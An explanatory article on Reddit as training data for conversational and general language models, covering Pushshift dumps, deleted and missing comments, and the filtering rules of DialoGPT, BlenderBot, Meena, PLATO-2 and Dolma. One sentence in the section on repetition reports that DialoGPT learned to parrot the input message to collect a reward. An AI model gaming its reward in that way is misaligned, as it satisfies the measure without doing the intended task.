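# Reddit as training data for dialogue and language models: cleaning rules, bot filtering and remaining biases

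## What is Reddit's data, and why were conversational models trained on it?

Reddit is an American discussion website that Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian launched in June 2005. Its users post links and text, comment on them, and vote on each other's posts. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used bulk copies of these discussions to train language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. They first trained conversational models this way, and later general-purpose ones. The copies contain billions of messages and record which message each reply was answering. They also contain automated posts, deleted comments and abuse, and reflect the preoccupations of one website's users, so anyone who trains on them has to decide what to remove.

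### Threads, scores and the parent link

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, each devoted to one subject. Any registered user can create a subreddit, and volunteer moderators set its rules and remove posts that break them. A discussion starts with a submission, either a link or text. Other users reply with comments, and they can reply to each other's comments indefinitely. The submission and all its comments form a thread. Readers vote posts up or down. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and posts with many upvotes are shown more prominently.

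Each comment answers exactly one earlier message, its parent, so a thread has the shape of a tree. Take a small one, with a submission S and five comments:

```
S
├── A
│   ├── C
│   │   └── E
│   └── D
└── B
```

Suppose A and B reply to S, C and D reply to A, and E replies to C. Each of these six messages is 50 tokens long, for a total of 300 (a token is the unit of text a model reads, on average about four characters of English). Following the replies back from E gives C, then A, then S, which is the conversation E's writer was joining. The writer may well have read B and D, but was not answering them.

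### What a comment looks like in the archive

Most researchers got their Reddit data from Pushshift, a project that has collected the site's posts since 2015 and published them as dumps, bulk files that each cover one month. Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, describe the format. There is one set of files for submissions and another for comments, and every line of a comment file is one comment. With their illustrative values filled in, and the less important fields left out, a line looks like this:

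```
{
  "id": "dbumnq8",
  "author": "example_username",
  "subreddit": "AskReddit",
  "link_id": "t3_51954r",
  "parent_id": "t1_dbu5bpp",
  "body": "This is an example comment",
  "score": 5,
  "created_utc": 1483228803
}
```

The `body` is the comment's text. The time is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is three seconds past midnight, Greenwich time, on 1 January 2017. The `link_id` identifies the submission at the top of the thread, and the `parent_id` identifies the message that this comment replies to. In the example, the parent is another comment, because its identifier has the prefix t1, while submissions have the prefix t3. For a comment directly under the submission, the two fields would hold the same identifier. Rebuilding a thread means collecting all the records with one `link_id` and attaching each to its parent.

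Reddit deliberately blurs the scores it shows to hinder spam bots, so a recorded score of 5 is only approximate. None of the fields that Baumgartner and colleagues list gives a comment's language or shows whether the account belongs to a person or a bot. Anyone who needs this information has to infer it from the text, the author's name or the subreddit.

Jason Baumgartner, who started Pushshift, could collect all this because Reddit numbers its posts in sequence. Gaffney and Matias (2018) describe his method in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, based on their correspondence with him. His program worked through the numbers in batches of 100, converted them to base 36 (digits 0 to 9, then letters a to z), which Reddit uses for its identifiers, and requested the matching posts. Reddit returned every public post it found and a stub for each deleted one. The batches were independent,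 so many could run at once. The identifier in the example, dbumnq8, is 29,014,743,968 in decimal, which overstates the number of comments because Reddit skipped several billion numbers in October 2007.

In principle this procedure captures everything public, but Gaffney and Matias found gaps in the data. Baumgartner published the first release on 2 July 2015. It contained over 1.65 billion comments written between October 2007 and May 2015, according to *Time Is of the Essence* (2016), an early study that used the data to examine how networks grow. Pushshift kept collecting new posts as they appeared. By the time of the 2020 paper, the archive covered June 2005 to April 2019 and contained 651,778,198 submissions and 5,601,331,385 comments from 2,888,885 subreddits. At the end of that period, users were adding about five million comments a day.

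### How a reply becomes a training example

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the total penalty.

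For conversation, the usual training example is a context-response pair: some earlier messages, and the reply that the model must predict from them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, a Microsoft project, write the probability of a reply as a product over its tokens. If tokens 1 to *m* are the context and tokens *m* + 1 to *N* are the response, then

$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{context}) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

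In the small thread above, comment E gives a pair whose context is S, A and C (150 tokens) and whose response is E (50 tokens), so *m* is 150 and *N* is 200. Comment B gives a pair with only S as its context. Every comment yields one pair in this way, and no human has to label anything, because the person who wrote the comment already supplied the right answer. (A right answer, anyway. A and B are both replies to S, and the model sees each of them as correct.)

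Such pairs can also train a model to choose replies from a list instead of writing them. Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues (2016) trained a network to do this at Google, in *Conversational Contextual Cues*. They started with 2.1 billion comments under 133 million posts in 326,000 subforums, and filtering left about 550 million usable pairs. For each real pair, they made a false one by replacing the reply with a random Reddit comment, and they trained the network to tell the two apart. At test time, it scored the candidate replies and picked the one with the highest score.

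One of their examples shows how earlier messages affect the choice of reply to a question about whether someone will watch the bulls. If the earlier context mentions living in a village, the network scores a reply about visiting the farm above one about watching them on TV, by 98.35 to 94.24. If the context mentions Chicago, the TV reply scores higher, by 95.35 to 93.91. The margins are small, but the question is the same in both cases, so the change in ranking must come from the context.

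### Why Reddit and not something else

Large dialogue datasets were scarce before these archives appeared. Al-Rfou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 dialogue datasets in which only nine had more than 100,000 conversations and only one had more than five million. Film and television subtitles were the obvious large alternative, but subtitle files don't identify the speakers. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained on subtitles by assuming that each sentence came from a different character than the one before, and acknowledged that the same character could be speaking twice in a row. Even consecutive lines from different speakers might come from different scenes. Reddit's parent link records which post or comment each comment replies to, so researchers don't have to guess whether one message answers another.

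*A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2019) gives some idea of how useful Reddit is for training conversational models. The researchers, at the London company PolyAI, turned 3.7 billion Reddit comments into 727 million context-response pairs, and 441 million lines of English subtitles into 317 million pairs. They then tested whether models could pick the real reply from 100 candidates, the other 99 drawn at random, so guessing would score 1%. Their best model, trained separately on each collection, found the real reply 61.3% of the time on Reddit and 30.6% on subtitles.

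Part of the gap comes from Reddit's range of subjects rather than the parent link. A reply drawn at random will often be about the wrong subject, which makes it easy to reject. BM25, which does little more than match keywords, also did far better on Reddit (27.6% against 10.9% on subtitles). Still, this partly reflects a real difference in the data, since a Reddit reply tends to be about the thing it replies to, while a line of subtitles often isn't, or its words don't show the connection.

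The other alternative was to pay people to chat. This produces clean, friendly, two-person conversation on whatever subject the researcher wants, but very little of it. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) used four such collections for Facebook's BlenderBot, totalling 460,000 utterances. The Reddit data it used contained 1.5 billion comments, more than three thousand times as many.

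Twitter also offered scale, and researchers had built reply-writing systems on it before Reddit. But Twitter capped message length and Reddit did not, which Al-Rfou and colleagues thought made Reddit's text more natural. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey of the field, put Reddit at about 3.2 billion dialogue turns in July 2018, but reported that most social media data could not be redistributed, so nearly every group built and tested on its own private subset. Pushshift's public dumps eased this problem, as did scripts released by Henderson and colleagues, which rebuild the same Reddit pairs, with the same training and test split, for anyone who runs them on the same input.

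Reddit also has plenty of informal writing. Human chat is informal and full of abbreviations and mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues note, and a model trained only on newspapers and encyclopedias will not learn this style. In 2014, the most common comment on Reddit was "Thanks!", which users posted 52,259 times, followed by "Yes." with 50,923. A sad-face emoticon was fourth.

Imitating Reddit's informal style well doesn't necessarily make a model a good conversation partner. When Zhang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare replies, they sometimes preferred those from a DialoGPT variant tuned to avoid bland answers over those written by real Reddit users. The researchers explained that many of the real replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes the crowdworkers didn't know.

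Reddit threads are also group discussions rather than chats between two people, and Roller and colleagues note that the data stays noisy even after cleaning. Their results support this. They measured perplexity, which is a measure of how uncertain a model is about each token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Their model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on Reddit alone, had a perplexity of 15.70 on one of the crowdsourced collections, in which strangers get to know each other. After a short further round of training on the four crowdsourced sets, its perplexity fell to 8.74. They therefore used Reddit for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns the language and a great deal about the world. They used the small, clean sets for fine-tuning, the later stage in which it learns how to behave.

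### From chatbots to general models

Al-Rfou's 2016 network only ranked replies. DialoGPT wrote its own in 2019, after training on 147 million exchanges from Reddit threads dated 2005 to 2017. BlenderBot followed in April 2020, trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. All three were built for conversation and used Reddit as their main source of it.

After that, Reddit became one source among many. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) combined the BlenderBot data with books, news and web pages, about 180 billion tokens in total, to train Meta's general language models. Falcon, a family of open models from 2023, took about 5% of its training text from a conversational mix of Reddit, Stack Overflow, Hacker News and other sources. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, includes about 80 billion tokens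 of Reddit, roughly 3% of the total. This text comes from 378 million submissions and comments dated December 2005 to March 2023. It stops there because Reddit cut off free bulk access that spring. Dolma's Reddit portion is still about forty times as large as DialoGPT's whole Reddit set (72 billion words against 1.8 billion), and the developers had to clean it just as the chatbot builders did.

### Reddit's text and Reddit's links

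OpenAI trained GPT-2, the language model it released in 2019, on WebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. People sometimes say that GPT-2 "was trained on Reddit", which is true only in this indirect sense. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, OpenAI wanted pages that some human had found worth reading, but checking the web by hand would have cost far too much. So it collected the outbound links in Reddit submissions with a score of at least 3, about 45 million links, and kept the text of the linked pages. According to the documentation of OpenWebText2, a later public collection built on the same idea, the links ran up to December 2017 and OpenAI left out Wikipedia.

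WebText therefore reflects what Reddit's voters liked, while the Pushshift dumps contain what its commenters wrote, so a problem in one may not affect the other. Removing bots' comments from a dump doesn't change WebText, which never included comments. A preference among Reddit's users for certain news sites would shape WebText directly, but it would affect the comments only through what people say about the articles.

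Some models were trained on both Reddit comments and the pages Reddit users linked to. DialoGPT's best versions started from GPT-2, which had already been trained on linked pages, and were then trained on the comments. OPT's training data included OpenWebText2, which consists of linked pages, as well as the Pushshift data. It is hard to tell afterwards whether a given habit in such a model came from Reddit's conversations or from the linked pages.

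## What is missing from the dumps, and what happens to deleted comments?

Reddit users can delete their posts and comments, and moderators can remove them, but the replies often stay up. A copy of the site therefore includes some comments whose text is gone. Pushshift's dumps are also missing some records entirely, for other reasons.

### What a deletion leaves in the record

The trace depends on who acted, and on whether they deleted a comment or a whole account:

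| What happened | Comment's text | Author's name |
|---|---|---|
| The author deleted the comment | `[deleted]` | `[deleted]` |
| A moderator removed the comment | `[removed]` | no longer public |
| The author deleted the account | still there | `[deleted]` |

A comment with no author name can still have its text. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of academic research on the site, cites an estimate that about 25% of comments have `[deleted]` as their author. Missing text is much rarer, at least in some subreddits. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of r/antiwork, started with 12.1 million comments from Pushshift and dropped placeholders and bot comments, which together made up 3.9% of the total.

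Placeholders such as `[deleted]` must be removed because a model would learn to write them. Suppose that 3 in every 100 replies in the training data consist of the word `[deleted]`. The average penalty in training is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so training would push the model towards giving `[deleted]` a probability of about 3%. A chatbot that picks replies at random according to their probability would then answer `[deleted]` about three times in 100. One that searches for the most probable reply could do it far more often, because real replies divide the other 97% among millions of different wordings.

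### How one deletion can cost four comments

A placeholder also causes problems when it is used as context. If the author of A deletes it in the small thread from the previous section, C and D reply to a message that nobody can read, and the conversation leading to E is missing a message in the middle.

Roller and colleagues trained BlenderBot to write each comment from the thread leading up to it, so they dropped every deleted or removed comment together with all the replies beneath it. Because A was deleted, this rule also drops C, D and E, leaving only B of the five comments. If E had been deleted instead, the rule would have dropped only E.

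Soldaini and colleagues drop only the deleted document. Dolma stores each submission and each comment as a separate document, so C, D and E never had A as context and can stay if they pass the other filters.

The difference grows with depth. If each comment has the same independent chance *p* of being a placeholder, a comment *d* levels below the submission survives subtree removal with probability

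$$(1-p)^d$$

With *p* at 4%, the survival rate is 96% for direct replies to the submission and 75% at level seven, the deepest that BlenderBot's rules allow. Under Dolma's rule it would be 96% at every level. Deletions probably cluster in heated exchanges, in which case subtree removal loses somewhat fewer comments than the formula suggests. But Roller and colleagues also drop the whole subtree when a comment fails one of their other tests, for example because it contains a link.

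The field that the filter checks matters a great deal. If a quarter of comments have `[deleted]` as their author, a filter that wrongly treats all of them as deleted comments would keep only 13% of the comments at level seven.

### Early copies and late copies

These filters can only act on a comment's text as it was when copied. If its author deletes the comment later, the dump still has the full text and does not mark it as deleted. Anyone who copies the comment after the deletion gets only the placeholder. Pushshift records the time of collection in a field called `retrieved_on`, so researchers can at least work out how old each comment was when Pushshift copied it.

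Most deletions happen soon after posting. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, studied submissions to three large advice subreddits, r/Advice, r/AmItheAsshole and r/relationship_advice. Two days after posting, between 11% and 31% of sampled users had deleted their post. In another sample, checked more than five months after the first posts went up, users had deleted between 43% and 54% of submissions. Reagle also followed 5,390 new submissions for 100 days. Most deletions came within the first day or week, and by day 40 there were only a few a day.

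Pushshift often collected posts within 24 hours, so its dumps should contain many that their authors later deleted. But Pushshift only began in 2015, so it copied comments from early years such as 2007 long after they were posted, and got only those that had survived until then. Training on the whole archive therefore means using much more deleted text from some years than from others.

Even data collected soon after posting lacks whatever moderators' software removes immediately. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) warns that these early removals could bias research on social media, and notes that the moderation logs that would show what was removed are typically not public. Data collected later also lacks whole forums. Thakur (2024), in *An Anomaly in Reddit's Data*, requested comments by random identifier and found a spike in inaccessible comments from around 2019 and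 2020, which he attributes to Reddit's mass ban of subreddits in 2020.

### Can people get their comments out?

An early copy keeps posts and comments that users later delete. Reagle interviewed 30 people who had deleted advice posts. Ten did so because they feared exposure, often by someone who might browse their profile, and nine because they had got their answer. Others had changed their minds or felt attacked. Of those who discussed archives, eleven hadn't known about them and six had. Sixteen weren't worried that their posts might survive there, and only three were even moderately worried. Most were concerned about someone connecting the post to them.

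This is weak evidence that people don't mind. Only about 7% of the users Reagle contacted replied, and people who delete posts for privacy may be the least likely to answer a stranger's questions about their deletions. He also asked about archives and reposting bots, not language models.

Some deleted text survives on Reddit itself. In r/AmItheAsshole, a moderation bot immediately copies each new post into a comment, without the author's name, so that the discussion still makes sense if the author deletes the original. Filtering out deleted submissions doesn't remove this copy, but a bot filter should.

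Pushshift accepted requests to remove data, but its backlog at one point exceeded a year. Meanwhile, websites such as Unddit used its data to show readers what had disappeared from a thread. Archivesort ran for a while on old dumps that still contained posts Pushshift had since removed. In a blog post, *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, Reagle lists Pushshift's slow handling of requests, and its requirement that users opt out separately, among the purported reasons Reddit ended its access. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, Reddit ended that access on 1 May 2023, and Pushshift's existing archives went offline a week later. By then, others were sharing posts from June 2005 to December 2022 as a torrent, a download that passes directly between users' computers.

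Arctic Shift, a later archive, has its own removal form and links to separate ones for Pushshift and for PullPush, another archive. A person who wants a comment removed from all three has to ask each one, and there are further copies elsewhere. *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive*, a re-upload on the model and dataset sharing site Hugging Face, offers every comment and submission since 2005, according to its description. Soldaini and colleagues promised a tool for requesting removal from Dolma. These requests can't delete files that people have already downloaded or remove the text from a model that has already trained on it.

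### Which comments moderators remove

Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, compared early and late copies of comments to find out what moderators remove. Their program saved public comments as users posted them and requested each one again 24 hours later. When the text had changed to `[removed]`, they retrieved the original from their saved copy. They collected 4,605,947 removed comments this way between May 2016 and March 2017. They excluded comments that users had deleted themselves, because everyone they consulted felt that using those was different from using comments removed by moderators.

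They then set aside 1,051,623 comments (23% of the total) that were replies to other removed comments. Moderators had told them that removing a comment sometimes automatically removes all its replies, so a reply can disappear without breaking any rule. Presumably some of these were reasonable answers to an insult. Reddit's moderation therefore removes some subtrees before researchers start cleaning the data.

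The researchers trained one classifier for each of the 100 subreddits with the most removals, which supplied 2.8 million of the remaining comments. Each classifier predicted whether its subreddit's moderators would remove a given comment. The researchers ran all 100 on every removed comment, and if at least 85 predicted removal, they took this as a sign that the comment broke a norm shared across most of Reddit. Software sorted these comments into ten topics, and three people labelled each topic after reading ten examples.

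This produced eight norms. Five concern abuse or pornography: misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, name-calling and pornographic links. The other three concern dissent. Moderators removed criticism and abuse of themselves, attacks on Reddit or particular subreddits, and views on Donald Trump that went against the subreddit's, whether it supported or opposed him.

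Dropping removed comments makes the training text less abusive, but it probably also makes each subreddit look more united than it was. It's hard to say by how much. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert identify types of comment but don't estimate how common each is, and their ten months of data include the 2016 US presidential election, when arguments about Trump peaked. The agreement among subreddits is also only predicted, since no moderator outside the original subreddit judged the comment.

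Deletion and removal rates vary by subject. In Reagle's 2022 figures for a group of subreddits on mental health, addiction and similar subjects, users had deleted 32% of submissions and moderators had removed 16%. In a group on technology, users had deleted 20% and moderators had removed 38%. A late copy would therefore lose more of the personal posts to user deletion and more of the technical ones to moderation. Moderators' strictness also changes over time. In r/AmItheAsshole, they had removed 14% of submissions from 2018 and 78% of those from 2022. All these figures are for submissions, and Reagle notes that comments are typically less revealing.

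### Records that never reached the dumps

A deleted comment leaves a stub, but Gaffney and Matias found that other records were missing entirely. When they plotted daily activity for a sample of subreddits, some had comments dated before the first submission. That is impossible in a complete dataset, because every comment belongs to a submission.

They looked for two signs of loss. One was a dangling reference, where a comment names a parent or submission that isn't in the dump. The other was a skipped number in Reddit's sequence of identifiers. Up to February 2016 they counted 943,755 skipped numbers for comments and 1,539,583 for submissions, or 0.043% and 0.65% of the data. By June 2017 the counts had reached 35.8 million and 27.8 million. (Their number of dangling references is less certain. The paper gives 101,257 comments and 405,911 submissions, and then gives the same two figures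 for the missing posts that turned out to be retrievable.)

A skipped ID number may belong to a post in a private subreddit, or Reddit may never have used it, so it isn't necessarily a lost post. The number of gaps rose sharply during the 2015 blackout, when moderators made their subreddits private in protest. The gaps were also spread very unevenly across subreddits, with 78 missing at least a fifth of their comments and 1,755 missing at least a fifth of their submissions.

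Gaffney and Matias thought studies of individual users' histories were most at risk. The average user in their sample had written 96.6 comments. If each comment has a 0.043% chance of being missing, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of them is. For the most prolific 2% or so of users, the chance was 50% or more. Gaffney and Matias also rated the risk as high for studies of who talks to whom, moderate for comparisons of how much different subreddits post, and minimal for machine learning. One group retrained its hate-speech classifiers after filling some of the gaps and found no substantial difference. The risk seems minimal for dialogue models too, although a missing submission does more damage than a missing comment because every direct reply to it loses its context.

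Baumgartner responded by requesting the missing numbers again. He filled the gaps he could up to February 2016 and said he would double-check later data. Baumgartner and colleagues credit the criticism with improving Pushshift's validation, but copies from other sources may still have the old gaps.

Jack Hessel and colleagues, whose own studies were on the high-risk list, did a separate repair in 2018, described in *Reddit Dataset Update*. They requested every missing number three times and recovered about 10%, including 2.6 million comments from before 2016. Gaffney and Matias had given a maximum of 943,755, so the original estimate was probably too low. The recovered comments added only 0.125% to the collection, and the key results of both studies held up when the group reran them.

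New gaps kept appearing. Pushshift stopped collecting comments from 25 to 27 January 2021, during a surge in GameStop's share price that users of r/wallstreetbets had helped start. *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021), a study of that episode, had to collect 234,881 threads again directly from Reddit, which added 322,773 comments.

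## Which text rules decide whether a comment stays?

After removing deleted comments, researchers test the text of those that remain. They check features such as a comment's length, whether it contains a link, and how much of it consists of letters, and drop it if it fails any test. These tests are crude but fast enough to run on billions of comments, and they can greatly change which comments are kept. BlenderBot and Dolma both drew on Pushshift's dumps, but their length limits alone leave them with almost no comments in common.

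### From one list to the next

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2018) published one of the earliest lists of text rules for Reddit comments in *Learning Semantic Textual Similarity from Conversations*. They wanted a model that could tell when two sentences mean the same thing, and reasoned that such sentences tend to get the same replies. They started with 2.4 billion comments and dropped any with 350 characters or more, any in which at most 70% of the characters were letters, and any that began with "https", "/r/" or "@". This left about 600 million pairs.

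Two chatbots from 2020 had longer lists of rules. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's Meena and identifies its data only as message trees from "public domain social media conversations", which fits Reddit but doesn't confirm it. *PLATO-2* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The chatbot's English version learned from Pushshift's Reddit comments.

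Here are their main text rules, along with those of four collections discussed earlier. Most of the teams also filtered by author, language or offensiveness.

| Collection | Length kept | Other text rules | Size after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2018 | under 350 characters | over 70% letters; no "https", "/r/" or "@" at the start | about 600 million pairs |
| PolyAI, 2019 | 9 to 128 characters | any others are only in the code | 727 million pairs |
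| DialoGPT, 2019 | context and reply together up to 200 words | no links, square brackets, repeated words or bland replies | 147 million dialogues |
| Meena, 2020 | 2 to 128 tokens | at least 70% letters; no links; no message repeated over 100 times; no high overlap with the parent | 867 million pairs |
| BlenderBot, 2020 | 5 characters to 128 tokens | no links | 1.5 billion comments |
| PLATO-2, 2020 | 2 to 128 tokens, and up to 1,024 characters | as Meena, plus no word over 30 characters and no `r/`, `u/` or `&amp` | 684 million pairs (English) |
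| Dolma, 2024 | 500 to 40,000 characters (submissions from 400) | no personal data; no duplicates | 80 billion tokens |

Most of the sizes are hard to compare because they are in different units and cover different years. The figure for Dolma is also uncertain, since Soldaini and colleagues give 80 billion tokens in their text and 89 billion in their summary table. PolyAI kept about one comment in five. Its *conversational-datasets* script drops long, short and uninformative comments, and comments with no replies, according to its documentation.

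BlenderBot and PLATO-2 are the closest match. Both used Pushshift's archive up to July 2019, capped comments at 128 tokens, dropped links and dropped every reply beneath a failed comment. Yet PLATO-2 ended up with less than half as many examples as BlenderBot. Only Bao and colleagues, who built PLATO-2, list rules on letters, repeats, overlap, special strings and offensive words. Those rules probably account for much of the difference, although the two teams may also have treated replies to the submission itself differently.

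Some rules clearly passed from one list to the next. Meena's list has the same 70% threshold for letters as the 2018 one, except that a comment at exactly 70% now passes. All seven of Meena's tests reappear in some form in PLATO-2's list, with the same figures (2 and 128 tokens, 70% letters, 100 repeats). Soldaini and colleagues say they adapted PolyAI's pipeline for Dolma, but they can't have kept its length limits, because PolyAI rejects anything over 128 characters and Dolma rejects any comment under 500.

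### Length

The 128-token ceiling on comment length mostly reflects what models could handle in 2020, rather than which comments were worth learning from. Meena could take in 128 tokens of context and generate 128 tokens of reply, and BlenderBot and PLATO-2 had the same limits. A longer reply would have to be cut off, which would train the model to stop mid-sentence.

PolyAI's limit is also 128, but in characters, which is only about 32 tokens. Henderson and colleagues applied it to the reply and the message just before it. They kept earlier messages but trimmed them to 128 characters without splitting words.

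BlenderBot's rules also drop comments of more than 2,048 characters with no spaces. This has almost no effect, because the 128-token limit already excludes any comment that long unless its tokens average more than 16 characters each. Perhaps Roller and colleagues used the rule to quickly throw out long strings of junk before splitting the text into tokens.

The minimum lengths are meant to remove replies such as "lol" and "k", but they also remove some of the most ordinary things people say. BlenderBot's minimum of five characters drops "Yes." but keeps "Thanks!", two of Reddit's most common comments. PolyAI's minimum of nine drops both. It would also drop "Paris." as the answer to a question about the capital of France, even though that answer is complete.

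Dolma's minimum comment length is high enough to select a different kind of text from BlenderBot's rules. Dolma requires at least 500 characters, while BlenderBot allows at most 128 tokens, or about 512 characters at four characters per token. On this estimate, only comments of 500 to 512 characters pass both limits.

The actual overlap may be even narrower. BlenderBot's larger models used a vocabulary of only about 8,000 tokens, which splits words into more pieces than a larger vocabulary would. Meena's vocabulary was the same size, and its 40 billion words came to 61 billion tokens, or about 1.5 tokens per word. At that rate, BlenderBot's ceiling of 128 tokens is about 84 words, or 460 characters if each word and the space after it average five and a half characters. A typical comment at that ceiling would be too short for Dolma. Only comments with unusually long words or text that splits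 into unusually few tokens would pass both tests.

Dolma's 500-character minimum for comments is reasonable because each comment appears without the rest of its thread. A reply such as "Yes, twice" means nothing without the question it answers, and a longer comment is more likely to make sense alone. Soldaini and colleagues set a lower minimum of 400 characters for submissions because the submissions they looked at seemed better than the comments.

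Two models "trained on Reddit" can have trained on different kinds of comments. OPT reused BlenderBot's comments, which were short replies, while the Allen Institute's OLMo models trained on Dolma, whose Reddit comments were long enough to fill several paragraphs. A finding about Reddit's influence on one may not apply to the other.

### What counts as 70% letters?

The alphabetic share of a comment is the number of letters divided by the number of characters:

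$$\text{alphabetic share} = \frac{\text{letters}}{\text{characters}}$$

The Meena and PLATO-2 filters remove any message in which fewer than 70% of the characters are letters. Such messages are usually tables, price lists, computer code or pictures made of punctuation marks, which are of little use for training a chatbot to converse.

Whether an ordinary comment has a high enough share of letters to pass can depend on whether spaces count as characters. "I do not know :)" fails if they count, because only 10 of its 16 characters (62.5%) are letters. It passes if they don't, because the share rises to 10 of 12 (83%). Similarly, "10/10 would watch again" fails with 15 letters in 23 characters (65%) but passes with 15 in 20 (75%) when spaces are excluded.

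A rule that requires 70% of characters to be letters allows three other characters for every seven letters, or about 1.7 for a four-letter word. If spaces count as characters, the space after the word uses one of these, leaving about 0.7 for punctuation and digits. Otherwise, all 1.7 are available. Plain prose passes either way, but a short comment with an emoticon or a number may not.

None of the three papers that use the alphabetic rule specifies which count it used. PolyAI's public filtering code doesn't show it either, since Henderson and colleagues list no such rule. Anyone who rebuilds one of these datasets has to guess the count, and a wrong guess changes which short, informal comments are kept.

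The papers also don't define "letter". Bao and colleagues give one list of rules for both their English and Chinese data. If only A to Z counted as letters, the 70% rule would delete practically all the Chinese, but they kept 1.2 billion Chinese examples. Either their program counts Chinese characters as letters, or they didn't apply the rule to Chinese.

Some comments fail the letter requirement however the letters are counted. A sad-face emoticon and the answer "42" contain no letters, and the final score of a football match contains few or none.

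### Links and markup

A model can't predict a web address from the conversation before it, except perhaps the name of the site. It also has no access to the linked page, so it can learn only to promise explanations from a comment like "This explains it better than I can" followed by an address. A model trained on many such comments would probably produce realistic addresses that lead nowhere. Links are also common in spam.

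Dropping every comment with a link probably tilts the data towards unsupported opinion, because a careful answer to a medical or historical question is more likely to contain a link than a guess is. A filter could delete only the address and keep the words around it, but the filtering rules for DialoGPT, Meena, BlenderBot and PLATO-2 drop the whole comment or exchange.

The rules differ in how much text they remove along with a link. Zhang and colleagues dropped a DialoGPT training example if there was a link anywhere in the reply or the context. The other three remove the comment and every reply below it. The 2018 rule was much narrower. It only checked whether a comment started with "https", so it missed links later in the comment and links that began with the older "http://".

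DialoGPT excludes any reply that contains a square bracket, because the bracket might be markup, such as a Reddit link written as `[text](address)`. This rule also removes a reply in which someone quotes a misspelling and adds "[sic]". It usefully removes the placeholders `[deleted]` and `[removed]` when they appear as replies, but it doesn't apply to the context, so a placeholder could remain there.

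PLATO-2's list excludes messages that contain `r/` or `u/`, which Reddit users put before the names of subreddits and other users. A program that searches only for those characters will also drop comments containing "either/or" or "you/me". The list also forbids `&amp`. Reddit's data feed writes an ampersand as `&amp;`, so a comment that mentions R&D or AT&T fails unless someone has converted the text back first. The limit of 30 characters per word catches long addresses, file paths and random keystrokes, but few English words.

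### Repetition and copying

DialoGPT's filtering rules exclude replies with "word repetitions of at least three words". This could mean one word three times in a row, or a three-word phrase that occurs more than once. Either way, the rule catches "lol lol lol lol", and it may also catch "no, no, no" or the chorus of a song. The concern about repetition is reasonable, because models tend to fall into loops when generating text. Roller and colleagues addressed this during generation by preventing BlenderBot from producing the same three-token sequence twice.

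Another rule, used for both Meena and PLATO-2, drops any message that occurs more than 100 times in the data. It should work well on automatic notices and advertisements, which repeat exactly, but it also catches common human replies. The "Thanks!" comments from 2014 alone would exceed the limit hundreds of times over, and "No problem" and "What happened?" must exceed it too. The limit also stays at 100 whatever the size of the dataset, so doubling the data would by itself push more ordinary phrases over it.

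The rule can remove good answers. If someone asks "Why?" and gets three careful paragraphs in reply, the rule removes the question because it is too common. Both teams drop everything beneath a removed message, so the reply is lost too.

Dolma's rule against duplicates is stricter but does much less harm. It keeps one copy of each comment and drops the rest. Soldaini and colleagues wanted to reduce "copypasta", blocks of text that users paste into one thread after another as a joke. The rule doesn't affect common short replies such as "Thanks!" because Dolma has no comments under 500 characters, and two people almost never write the same 500 characters independently.

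A Bloom filter was used to find the copies among hundreds of millions of documents. The filter is a long row of bits that all start switched off. For each document, the program uses the text to calculate several positions in the row. If the bits there are all on already, it treats the document as a copy. Otherwise, it switches them on. Identical texts always lead to the same positions, so the filter never misses an exact copy. Occasionally, other documents have already switched on all the bits for a new document, and the program drops it by mistake. A copypasta with one name changed leads to different positions and usually gets through. This is a weakness because people often change a name or two as part of the joke.

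Meena's and PLATO-2's rules also drop a reply if its short word sequences overlap too much with those of its parent message. Neither paper gives the sequence length or the overlap threshold.

Training on comments that repeat the comments they reply to could encourage a model to parrot its input. Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding DialoGPT for replies from which a second model could work out the original message. DialoGPT soon learned to repeat the message, since that was the easiest way to earn the reward.

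Many of those echoes are quotations, because Reddit users often copy a sentence from the message they are answering and put their response underneath. Adiwardana and colleagues remove quoted text as well as applying the overlap test. A comment that quotes a paragraph and then disputes it can stay if they remove the quotation first, but may be lost if they run the test first. PLATO-2's list includes the test but not the removal of quotations, so it probably loses more of these comments, which often answer an argument point by point. It would also lose jokes that repeat a sentence with one word changed.

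### DialoGPT's test for bland replies

Chatbots tend to give answers like "I don't know", which fit almost any conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues tested such answers with GenericBot, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's. GenericBot did worse only when they were also asked whether each sensible reply was specific to the conversation. None of its replies were, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's.

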